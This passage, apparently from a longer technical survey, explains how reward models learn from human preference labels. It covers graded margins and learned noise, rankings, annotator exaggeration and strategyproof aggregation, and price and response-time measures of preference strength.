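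Khorasani and colleagues prove when known margins determine q if the margin m is subtracted from the gap before dividing by q, giving s = (gap − m)/q. Suppose we know s and m exactly for several comparisons on one prompt. These values determine q unless we can assign each answer a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two answers compared.

Three answers are enough to see why. The gaps for A over B and for B over C must add up to the gap for A over C, so

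s(A, B) + s(B, C) − s(A, C) = −(m(A, B) + m(B, C) − m(A, C)) / q.

If all three margins are 1 and the values of s are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the left side is −0.5 and the right side is −1/q, so q = 2. The gaps are then q × s + m, or 2, 2 and 4. If the margins had been 1, 1 and 2, both sides would be zero for every q. So we can work out the noise from the margins only if they don't add up the way true differences in reward would.

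The theorem offers little help with existing data. Its condition holds for none of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 training prompts and for 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3, leaving aside an answer compared with itself. Even on those 12, the labels don't supply exact values of s. Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate q by pooling information across prompts:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models with margins of 1, 2 and 3 and with q = 1. Each pilot trains on four of the groups.
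2. For each comparison, record the reward gap implied by the pilot that did not train on its prompt.
3. Fit a small network that predicts q from the prompt, using the loss −log σ((pilot gap − m)/q) and a penalty for moving q away from 1. Keep q between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1.
4. Fix these values of q and train the final model with them.

The fit raises q where the pilot's gap falls short of the margin, because a larger divisor reduces the penalty for the shortfall. In an early version that learned q and the final model together, nearly every q ended up close to the maximum of 2. A difficult prompt can cause a shortfall, as can annotator noise. Variation in answer length can also affect q, because DPO adds up its implied reward over every token. The most successful version therefore divides each answer's implied reward by the number of tokens in the answer.

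The table shows how often models trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat ordinary DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, according to a separate reward model.

| Method | Wins against DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Margins only | 54.8% | 51.4% to 58.2% |
| Margins and learned q | 55.8% | 52.4% to 59.3% |
| Margins and length normalization | 56.6% | 53.1% to 60.0% |
| Margins, length normalization and learned q | 65.3% | 62.0% to 68.6% |
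| SimPO, with length normalization but no grades | 58.9% | 55.6% to 62.4% |

Learning q clearly helped when combined with length normalization. In a direct comparison, that model beat its constant-q counterpart 57.7% of the time. Without length normalization the benefit was negligible, although that version used a q learned by a smaller model. The contribution of the grades is less clear, since SimPO doesn't use them and still did slightly better than the length-normalized version with margins and a constant q. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because each method was trained only once.

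Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted q need not measure annotation noise, and another of their experiments supports this. They trained a network to predict directly how much annotators' grades varied, but on prompts it hadn't trained on, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation. A 1-billion-parameter model that used these predictions to set q still won 54.4% of its comparisons with DPO, so better answers are not evidence that a method has measured the noise.

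### Rankings of several answers

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI asked annotators to rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, which is far more than an annotator could compare one by one in the same time. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer and then of the best among those left. For three answers,

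P(A, then B, then C) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C))) × e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C))).

If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 49%. The model follows from the same Gumbel noise as Bradley-Terry, so the probability that A ranks above B is still σ(r(A) − r(B)). Like pairs, rankings don't fix the unit of the reward scale.

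Rankings do show which preferences go together. Suppose half of a crowd ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is then even, as it would be if everyone were indifferent and all six orders were equally common. Rankings distinguish the two crowds because B is always second in the divided crowd but comes first a third of the time in the indifferent one. Like a repeated comparison, a ranking links several judgments by the same person, and anonymous pairs lose that link.

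Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a general version of this. If annotators belong to unknown types with different preferences, pairwise choices can't identify the mix of types, but rankings of three or more answers can. Raheja and Pochhi conclude that developers who want to model annotator types explicitly need rankings.

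The result depends on its assumptions. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that if there are exactly two types and each follows its own Bradley-Terry model, pairwise votes do identify both types in almost every case, given enough answers. This is plausible because the number of vote shares grows faster than the number of unknowns as answers are added. Three answers give three vote shares for five unknowns (two reward gaps for each type and the share of people who belong to one of them), while five answers give ten vote shares for nine unknowns. However, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) shows that even complete rankings can't separate two Plackett-Luce types if there are only three answers, and warns against reading too much into the fitted parameters.

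Most prompts in preference datasets have only two answers, so a ranking would add nothing to a pairwise comparison. A developer would have to collect more answers for each prompt, or assume that an annotator type's preferences carry over from one prompt to another. Even once the types are known, the rewards of different types have no common unit.

### Who decides how far apart the grades are?

Annotators determine the order of the grades, but developers usually choose the distances between them. Llama 2's margin for "significantly better" was three times its margin for "slightly better". With soft labels of 95% and 75%, the ratio is 2.7. Khorasani and colleagues chose the spacing for the other methods they tested by trying several values and keeping the one whose model scored best. For DPO with an offset, they settled on margins of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. For MMPO, a soft-label method, they settled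 on targets of 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%, which correspond to gaps of 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6. Because these values were chosen by model score, they are not evidence of how much better annotators found the answers.

Learned thresholds don't fully solve this problem. Training places them so that logistic noise of a fixed size reproduces the frequency of each grade, which means the distances between them are measured in units of that noise. If the actual noise differs between prompts, the same distance means different things on different prompts. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the reward gap for every training pair falls between the right thresholds for its label, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by a number above 1 always lowers the loss. They add a penalty to stop the thresholds growing forever, and the strength of that penalty partly determines the size of the reward gaps.

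Even rough grades can correct a serious mistake. The hotel guest would truthfully call the kettle room "slightly better" and the quiet room "much better". Giving those grades margins of 1 and 3 puts the quiet room ahead, whereas her choice frequencies favoured the kettle. But the quiet is worth forty times as much to her as the kettle, so these margins still understate the difference. A developer could stretch the scale to fit her case, but "much better" has no upper limit. An answer can be "much better" than a clumsy one or than one that recommends a dangerous drug dose, and both comparisons get the same margin however the grades are spaced.

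## What happens when annotators exaggerate or are overconfident?

The hotel guest was honest when she called the kettle room "slightly better" and the quiet room "much better". If she calls both "much better" to get the clerk to hold whichever room she wants that night, the clerk can't tell which matters more to her. Annotators can overstate their preferences in the same way. The damage depends on what the label can record, how the training loss uses it, and why they exaggerate.

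### What each kind of label lets people overstate

An annotator who can only mark a winner can't directly claim a strong preference, but she can exaggerate by picking the same response more consistently or by labeling more pairs than other people. Suppose ten annotators each pick A over B 40% of the time, so the reward gap is −0.41. If one of them decides to pick A every time, A's share rises to 46% and the gap to −0.16. If she also labels three times as many pairs as anyone else, A's share reaches 55%, which puts A ahead. Her record looks just like that of a very consistent annotator with a high b. A limit on labels per person would hold A's share to 46%, but it wouldn't reveal that she had exaggerated.

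Probability labels give annotators more room to exaggerate. Suppose annotators report how likely they are to prefer A, and the developer uses the reports as soft labels. Someone who would pick A 70% of the time but reports 95% moves the fitted reward gap from 0.85 to 2.94, about 3.5 times as far from zero. If everyone exaggerates their log odds by the same factor, the developer can cancel the effect by raising λ.

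If one annotator in ten exaggerates, the effect depends on how the developer combines the reports. When the other nine say 70%, averaging the probabilities keeps the reward gap at or below 0.99, even if the tenth says 100%. If the developer averages the log odds instead, a report of 99.99% raises the gap to 1.68, and more extreme reports raise it without limit.

With graded labels, the choice of loss can determine which response the reward model scores higher. In the table, 40% of annotators prefer A and 60% prefer B. The weight or margin is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better".

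| A's supporters say | B's supporters say | Gap with weights | Gap with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | "Slightly better" | −0.41 | −0.73 |
| "Much better" | "Slightly better" | +0.69 | −0.40 |
| "Much better" | "Much better" | −0.41 | −2.32 |

If everyone's true preference is slight, B should win. A's supporters can reverse that result by exaggerating under the weighted loss, but under the margin loss exaggerating only narrows B's lead.

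Exaggerating a label increases its push more under the weighted loss than under the margin loss. A label for A pushes the gap d upwards by m × σ(−d) under the weighted loss and by σ(m − d) under the margin loss. At d = 0, raising m from 1 to 3 triples the push of a weighted label, from 0.5 to 1.5, but raises the push of a margin label only from 0.73 to 0.95, and no margin can raise it above 1. A minority that calls its own preference "much better" can therefore overturn the majority's slight preference if it is just over 25% with weights, or just over 43% with margins.

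This protection can also produce the wrong ranking when nobody exaggerates. If A's supporters really do prefer A three times as strongly, A has twice as much total preference behind it and should win, but the margin loss still ranks B first.

When annotators on both sides exaggerate, the weights cancel and the weighted loss gives the same result as an ordinary vote. The margin loss also keeps the two responses in the same order, but more than triples the reward gap between them. Exaggeration that is harmless for best-of-N sampling could therefore still push an RLHF model much too far towards B.

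### Habit, overconfidence and strategy

Some people exaggerate by habit, which survey researchers call extreme response style. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026), in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, define it as a tendency to choose the ends of a scale partly regardless of the question's content. They say it often makes survey results less valid, but that the field had no clear estimate of how common it is across different scales and populations. Other people tend to give mild answers or stay near the midpoint, two of the nine response styles listed in *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling*.

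That paper also cites long-term research which found that response styles are fairly stable personal traits that analysts can control for. If an annotator's habit is the same on every pair, one correction factor per person may be enough. But the correction depends on how the habit is modeled. In *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023) compared two common models and found that they predict different answers. One is a tree model, which splits an answer into steps, such as choosing a side and then deciding whether to go to the end of the scale. If the last step depends only on style, "much better" is no more evidence of a strong preference than "slightly better" is. In the other model, a person's attitude and style together affect which category they choose, so an extreme answer is still some evidence of a strong preference.

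Overconfident annotators sincerely believe the 95% they report. The developer can check whether their confidence is justified by repeating comparisons, allowing for noise in both choices. If the repeats show that a reported 95% usually corresponds to 70%, the developer can multiply the reported log odds by 0.29. This works as long as the annotator's reports keep the same meaning. The adjustment corrects the annotator's certainty about a choice, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters to them.

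Strategic annotators exaggerate to gain influence, so their grades depend on how the developer uses them. If the developer discounts strong grades, these annotators may give more of them. Annotators who exaggerate out of habit should do so even on comparisons where they have no stake, whereas strategic annotators should exaggerate mainly where they expect to be outvoted. A developer could look for strategy by telling a random half of annotators that their grades will affect training and the other half that only their choices will. If the two halves say "much better" at different rates, habit alone couldn't explain the difference, but the cause might not be strategy either, because some people might take more care when they know their grades count.

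### When does misreporting pay?

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings. Two people rate an answer 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves 3. If all three are honest, the mean is 5. If the third person reports 0, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median is 6 either way. They explain that the median is strategyproof, meaning misreporting never helps, as long as each person only wants to move it closer to their own true rating.

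The guarantee fails if annotators care mainly about which answer wins. Suppose one annotator rates A at 7 and B at 6, a second rates A at 2 and B at 3, and a third rates A at 5 and B at 9. The medians are 5 for A and 6 for B, so B wins. If the first annotator, who prefers A, lowers her rating of B to 0, B's median falls to 3 and A wins.

Two-way choices can also reward misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes this to the Borda count that pooled reward learning implicitly uses. Among the 23 voters described earlier, C had 25 votes, B 24 and A 20. Nine of them rank B first, C second and A last. If two of the nine falsely choose A over C, C falls to 23 and B wins. If all nine do it, A, their last choice, wins with 29 votes. Strategic voters therefore need to know roughly how the others will vote and how many will misreport. Conitzer and colleagues note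 that not knowing this may weaken the incentive to misreport, but that developers can't rely on it.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, seem to contradict this. They prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof as annotators' choices become noiseless. The results differ because the trained model uses the rewards differently. In their proof, the model chooses at random between two answers, with Bradley-Terry probabilities, on the same mix of comparisons as in the training data. They also assume that each person's utility is a linear function of an answer's features. The model then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as drawing an annotator at random for each comparison and following their choice. A voter who falsely picks A over C only makes the model favour A over C more often. In the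 Borda example, the developer instead always takes the answer with the highest score, so a small change in the scores can change the winner. Best-of-N sampling works the same way, and RLHF with a small λ does so approximately.

### How one annotator can decide the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a separate reward to each annotator and then combine the rewards. In one example, two annotators judge answers by two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first annotator values only detail and the second only warmth. The total reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so A wins if both annotators are honest. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her reported reward for A falls to zero.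 The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so B wins and her true reward is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

They also show that a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose nine annotators each value A at 1 and B at 0, and a tenth values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B also has a decorative border that nobody values. The tenth annotator labels as if a border were worth slightly more than 9. The method then chooses B, and the total true reward falls from 9 to 0.01.

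With two-way choices, she would make this claim by picking bordered answers about 99.99% of the time. A method that fits her reward separately treats this consistency as an enormous preference. Ordinary pooling would limit her to a tenth of the votes, so even if she always chose B, A would still get 66% of the votes and a reward 0.65 higher than B's. The example also requires a method that lets one person report a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's. If the method scaled every annotator's rewards to the same overall size, the other nine would outweigh her.

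These examples assume that the strategic annotator knows the other annotators' preferences, the features of the answers and the method. Real annotators rarely know all this. A strategyproof method doesn't depend on their ignorance, because no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on people's preferences or the available policies, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, where k is the number of annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to random voting rules, which show that with at least three options, a strategyproof rule must either follow one person, always choose between the same two options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

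Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing that answer gives a total value of 9.9, while choosing any one annotator's favourite gives only about 1. A rule that can only choose between two fixed answers does even worse if neither is the shared second choice or anyone's favourite.

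Kleine Buening and colleagues escape this result by assuming that training can adjust each feature of the answers independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward to each annotator's comparisons, giving each feature a weight.
2. Calculate a range of plausible weights for each annotator.
3. Take the median weight across annotators for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
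4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If an annotator already wants more detail than the median, claiming to want ten times as much doesn't move the median. Annotators therefore do best by reporting honestly if everyone's weights are known exactly. When the weights are estimated from finite data, the most an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator.

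Both conditions are hard to meet. Training may not be able to make answers more detailed without also making them longer. The final layer of a language model can have thousands of features, while the workers who judged faces in the BoRaEM tests made about 61 comparisons each. With so few comparisons for so many features, the bound on the gain from misreporting would be too loose to be useful.

The method also ignores how strongly a minority feels. Suppose 70% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 30% give it +3. The average is +0.2, but the median is −1, however many annotators there are. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that their method approaches the best average reward as the number of annotators and the amount of data increase. That requires the median weight to approach the average, which doesn't happen with lopsided preferences like these.

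Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same problem when a method keeps only the direction of each vote. A minority with a strong preference can lose to a majority that barely cares, and the researchers prove that the worst-case loss has no limit. They also estimate the loss for real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, and find it limited in all four datasets. For kidneys and food donations, people mostly disagreed about how much things mattered rather than which way to choose. These results are encouraging, but the researchers estimated each person's preferences by fitting Bradley-Terry to their choices. Their measure of strength is therefore b × gap, so the true losses could be larger or smaller.

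### Paying for influence

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, keep the information about strength and make annotators pay for the influence it gives them. Annotators report probabilities for the possible answers. In one example without payments, one person would honestly give A 60% and everyone else would give it 20%. The pooling rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Honest reports give A 33%. If the first person reports 87% instead, A gets the 60% she wanted, however many other people there are. This rule is extreme. If the developer instead averaged reports from ten people, even a report of 100% from her would raise A only from 24% to 28%.

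Park and colleagues charge each annotator for the harm that their report does to the others. They measure harm by the distance between the pooled probability and each annotator's own probability. An annotator's charge is the total distance for everyone else, minus what that total would have been if the developer had pooled only the others' reports.

In an example with three people, one believes 60% and the other two report 20%. The pooled result is the mean, and the distance is the squared difference.

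| She reports | Pooled result | Her own distance | Her charge | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 100% | 47% | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

An annotator who exaggerates brings the result closer to her opinion, but her charge rises by more than she gains. Her total loss, which is her distance from the result plus the charge, equals everyone's combined distance from the result, apart from an amount she can't affect. The pooling rule minimizes that combined distance when she reports truthfully, so honesty minimizes her loss.

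The scheme assumes that everyone would trade the same amount of money for the same reduction in distance. An annotator who cares half as much about the charge as the scheme assumes can gain by exaggerating, and a rich annotator may care less about it than a poor one. The scheme also assumes that somebody can collect the charges. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax annotators or that AI companies could adjust their pay. Their experiments test personalized and combined reward models, but not whether charges make people honest.

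*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) assumes that workers want long-term influence or payment, and aims to give them more of either for truthful reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that annotators want to change what the trained model does. None of these motives describes an annotator who is paid by the hour and wants to finish quickly.

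### Do annotators really exaggerate strategically?

The evidence that annotators label strategically is mostly theoretical. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that annotators might misreport their preferences to promote narratives they favour, and Park and colleagues compare annotators to users who give extreme ratings online. Neither paper documents a case of annotators misreporting to steer a reward model.

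Manipulation is well documented on other platforms. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites troll farms and Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts in two years. The threat to reward models probably depends on who supplies the labels. A contractor who labels thousands of answers has little reason to care about any one of them and may not know how the developer will use the labels, while someone who rates a public chatbot's political answers may care a great deal. *Users as Annotators* points out that contracts, performance tests and gold questions aren't feasible for anonymous users, so the people with more reason to manipulate may also be the hardest to check.

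Habit and overconfidence therefore seem more immediate concerns than strategic exaggeration with paid annotators, since they require neither a motive nor knowledge of the training method. Strategic exaggeration deserves more attention when a developer trains on public feedback.

### Which remedies work?

In the earlier example, 40% of annotators call A "much better" and 60% call B "slightly better". B should win if A's supporters are exaggerating, and A should win if they mean it. The labels are identical either way, so any method that uses only these labels must get one of the two cases wrong. Fixing this requires more information or an assumption about the annotators.

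One way to correct for exaggeration is to divide each annotator's labels by that annotator's standard deviation. Suppose labels run from −3 to 3, with positive numbers favouring A. On two pairs, Ana reports +1 and −1, while Ben reports −3 and +3. Their standard deviations are 1 and 3, so after division Ana's labels are still +1 and −1, Ben's become −1 and +1, and the two annotators cancel out on each pair. This is the right result if Ben exaggerates, but if he really cares three times as much as Ana, the division removes a real difference in intensity.

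It can also remove differences between prompts. If Ben judges medical answers and Ana judges poems, his labels may be larger because the answers he compares differ more. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* makes a similar point about tests in which people rate possible responses to a situation. Skilled people also choose the ends of the scale when a response is clearly right or wrong, so the share of extreme ratings doesn't measure style alone. Assigning pairs to annotators at random would make their batches comparable on average, but it wouldn't show whether Ben cares more than Ana.

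Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable methods which normalize each person's scores separately can fail even when everyone agrees. In their example, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One person scores the first three items and another scores the last three, each on a different scale. If we rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 and average them, the four items get 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1. The gaps between successive items should be in the ratio 1:2:1, but the estimated gaps are in the ratio 1:4:1. Their method, Mehestan, finds a common scale by comparing people on items they have both scored. In simulations with 150 people and 300 items, it recovered the true scores well when people had enough items in common, but did worse than separate normalization when the data were very sparse. Most reward model data have just one label per pair, so annotators can't be compared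 on pairs they have both labeled.

Normalizing removes the benefit of tripling every label, but annotators can still concentrate their influence on certain pairs. Suppose an annotator has a preference of 2 on one pair and 1 on nine others, in varying directions. After normalization, her strongest label counts as about 1.75. If she reports no preference on the other nine pairs, it counts as 3.16. Doing so makes sense only if she expects her labels on those nine pairs to matter less. If every label has the same influence, she does best by reporting her preference strengths in their true proportions. Quadratic voting, in which the cost of a vote rises with the square of its weight, relies on the same mathematics.

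A developer could give each annotator a budget of strong labels, such as five uses of "much better" in every hundred comparisons. Someone who exaggerates about tone then has fewer strong labels left for accuracy, so the labels show which preferences matter most to that person. But a budget gives everyone the same number of strong labels, whether or not they care equally. An annotator whose hundred comparisons include twelve dangerous answers would have to call seven of the safer alternatives only "slightly better". Strategic annotators would also save their strong labels for comparisons where they expect a close vote.

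If all annotators grade the same set of pairs, called anchor examples, the developer can see how each person uses the scale. Translation researchers use a similar method. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) used 1,000 translation pairs with agreed scores to adjust for differences between groups of evaluators. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a report on a multilingual translation model, mixed a set of 500 such items into its evaluations and suggests that even 50 to 100 are useful for checking quality.

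SeamlessM4T used the average score on these anchor items to correct for strict or lenient groups. Strictness cancels out when one annotator compares two answers, so preference data need a correction for how widely each person spreads their grades. If Ben says "much better" on anchors where others say "slightly better", the developer can shrink his other grades. This assumes that the differences between the anchor answers matter equally to everyone, which is more plausible for obvious factual errors than for tone. The correction also can't recover distinctions from someone who calls every winner "much better", and an annotator who recognizes the anchors can grade them honestly and exaggerate elsewhere.

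**Medians.** In the 40–60 case, the median label is "B slightly better" whatever labels A's supporters give. They therefore can't win by exaggerating, but they also can't win when their preference really is much stronger. A median also needs several labels per pair, because with only one, a single annotator decides the result. SeamlessM4T had three people score each item, and added two more when the first three scores differed by two points or more.

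Allouah and colleagues address this with a regularized median, which chooses the score z that minimizes

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − score|,

where the sum runs over everyone who scored the item. No one person can move the result by more than L. With L = 0.1, a lone score of 3 moves it from 0 to only 0.1, and it takes 30 people giving that score to reach 3. Honest annotators face the same limit, so applying this to reward models with one label per pair would shrink nearly every preference to almost nothing.

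A developer could pay annotators according to how well they predict their own later choices. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability of repeating a choice and the outcome, which is 1 for a repeat and 0 otherwise. An annotator who picks A 70% of the time repeats a choice 58% of the time. If they state 95%, their average penalty is 0.38. If they state 58%, it is 0.24, the lowest possible. The developer can then convert the 58% back to a choice probability of 70%.

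This rewards honest confidence only if people don't change how they choose. An annotator who always picks the longer answer can truthfully predict 100% and avoid the penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) mentions output agreement, another way to pay people when the correct answers aren't known, which rewards them for matching one another. On questions of taste, this would encourage dissenters to report what they expect the majority to say.

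Repeats can show that someone is less certain than they claim, but not whether "much better" is an exaggeration.

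## Can preference strength be measured by money, response time or agreement?

The most direct way to measure preference strength is to ask annotators for a price, because an amount like €40 has a fixed size, unlike a rating of "much better". Developers can also record how long an annotator took to choose and how many others chose the same answer, which takes less effort. But both signals depend on how easily people notice a difference, so, like choice frequencies, they may be poor measures of how much the difference matters.

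### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would pay to replace one answer with another. The labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs of answers from the chatbot arena and Anthropic's HH dataset, and said this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message, and the price of a proper answer was 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", and the price of the better one was 0.13.

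The reward model learns to match the prices by minimizing

(r(preferred) − r(other) − w)²,

where w is the price. The DPO version applies the same loss to the reward gap that the language model implies. Squared error is lowest at the average price. If the hotel guest would say €30 for the quiet room one month and €50 the next, the fitted gap is €40, and it would still be €40 if her answers swung between €10 and €70. Under Bradley-Terry, noisier choices would shrink the gap. Prices can therefore separate strength from noise, as long as people's errors average out to zero.

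Whitfill and Slocum first tested whether prices for single answers predict which language model a person prefers overall. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could compare the models directly. DPO selects the model that wins on more prompts, while training on prices selects the one with the larger total price. The prices identified the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the labeller agreed with the prices in 32 of these and with DPO in 4, and was indifferent in 12. This is good evidence that prices contain information about preference strength that is missing from a record of which answer won. However, the same labellers set the prices and chose between the models, and some may have added up their own prices before choosing.

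The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the prices and compared it with one that they trained by ordinary DPO.

| Test | Trained on prices | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer in held-out pairs | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| The same, weighting each pair by its price | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 55.6% | 66.7% |
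| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 5.9% | 3.8% |

Both models were barely more accurate than chance on held-out pairs, and less accurate than chance on pairs that differ in substance. The price-trained model did better than the other on expensive pairs, as expected, because its training gave those pairs more influence. The style percentages equal 5 and 6 out of 9, so that sample may have had as few as nine pairs. On Arena-Hard, the price-trained model won about 55% more often, but that is only two more wins per hundred comparisons.

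The largest gains came from a simulation in which an existing reward model supplied the exact gap for every training pair and also judged the results. Training on these gaps gave a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and 2,000 steps of it did better than 14,000 steps of DPO. Accurate gaps could clearly help a lot, but the prices people give are noisier than the gaps in this simulation.

Two of Whitfill and Slocum's arguments against Bradley-Terry are weaker. The first is that the prices don't follow a logistic distribution, but Bradley-Terry assumes one only for repeated judgments of the same pair, and these prices come from thousands of different pairs. The second is that gaps learned from prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than gaps learned from choices. Squared error penalizes a wrong unit as well as wrong proportions. If two prices are 1 and 3 and the learned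 gaps are 2 and 6, the proportions are correct but the squared errors are 1 and 9. Since choices can't determine the unit, a correlation would be a fairer measure.

### Hypothetical money

Nobody in the study paid anything, and the prices people state often differ from what they would pay. If labellers overstated every price by 50%, only the unit of the reward scale would change. But if they overstated the value of safety because it sounds responsible, and didn't overstate the value of a funnier joke, the relative sizes of the measured preferences would be wrong too.

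Economists can use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism to give people a financial reason to state truthfully what something is worth to them. A person names a price, and the actual price is then drawn at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the one they named, they buy at the drawn price. Suppose a better answer is worth €5 to a user. If they name €8 and the draw is €7, they pay €7 for something worth €5 to them. If they name less than €5, they might miss a chance to buy the answer for less than it is worth to them, so they do best by naming €5.

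This would work only with people who want the answer. A paid annotator has no use for better advice about a stranger's medical problem, and might honestly name a price of zero. Whitfill and Slocum interpret the preferences they want to learn as the developer's, so their labellers were estimating what an improvement is worth to someone else. Five labellers may not estimate this well for millions of users. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeller's prices by that labeller's standard deviation, which removes any real difference in how much the five care.

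### When prices and choices disagree

In experiments since 1971, many people choose a safe bet over a risky one but name a higher price for the risky one. Some researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct them when asked. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices and prices can also conflict because they contain different amounts of noise.

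Suppose a lottery is worth €14 to someone, and we offer them a choice between the lottery and €15. If the noise in their choices has a standard deviation of €4, they choose the money 60% of the time. If we instead ask them to price the lottery, and the noise in their prices has a standard deviation of €1, they price it below €15 84% of the time. The percentages differ because the noise differs, although the preference is the same.

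O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 747 experiments on lotteries. In most of them, people chose the safer option more often than the prices they gave implied. Yet 80% to 90% of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences, provided that preferences and noise are both symmetric and unrelated to each other. Stricter tests, using data in which the same people gave choices and prices, rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, but the deviations had no consistent direction. These tests also assume normal distributions, which may explain some of the rejections.

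If preferences in those data were stable, choices would be noisier than prices. This is mildly encouraging for price labels, since comparisons were originally used partly because people give them more consistently than scores. But judging two long answers is very different from pricing a lottery. A developer could test whether this holds for long answers by asking the same annotators for both choices and prices on the same pairs, then repeating the questions a few days later.

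### How response time can reveal the gap

People usually decide faster when one option is much better. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until they have enough to decide. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average rate equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations. The person chooses A if the total reaches a, and B if it reaches −a. A larger a represents more caution, which makes choices slower but more consistent.

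*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(2a × gap)

average decision time = (a / gap) × tanh(a × gap).

The first is Bradley-Terry with b = 2a. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(a × gap). Dividing it by the average time cancels the tanh and leaves gap/a. The log odds of the choice are 2a × gap, so multiplying the two results cancels a as well:

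gap = √(½ × log odds × average choice / average time).

The table applies this to three annotators, with time in arbitrary units.

| Annotator | True gap | a | Picks the better answer | Average time | Log odds | Average choice / time | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, weak preference | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Cautious, weak preference | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
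| Hasty, strong preference | 3 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.15 | 3 | 6.0 | 3 |

The last two annotators make the same choices equally often, but the hasty one is nine times as fast, which reveals the stronger preference.

The formula works because the model fixes the size of the random fluctuations. The formula recovers how fast evidence builds up relative to those fluctuations, which depends on how easy a difference is to see as well as how much it matters. The hotel guest can't easily tell which key belongs to the quiet room, so her evidence builds slowly even though €40 is at stake. If she is equally cautious on both floors, the estimated gap for the kettle is still three and a half times the gap for quiet after her response times are added. Response times can correct for caution, but an important difference that is hard to see will still look small.

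### Replacing assumptions about noise

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses response times without assuming a drift-diffusion model. Choices don't even reveal which option someone prefers unless we assume something about the noise. Suppose a person perceives A as better than B by 1 on 70% of occasions and worse by 4 on the other 30%. They choose A 70% of the time, but A's average advantage is −0.5, so B is better for them. Bradley-Terry would rank A first because it assumes symmetric noise, and choices alone can't test that assumption.

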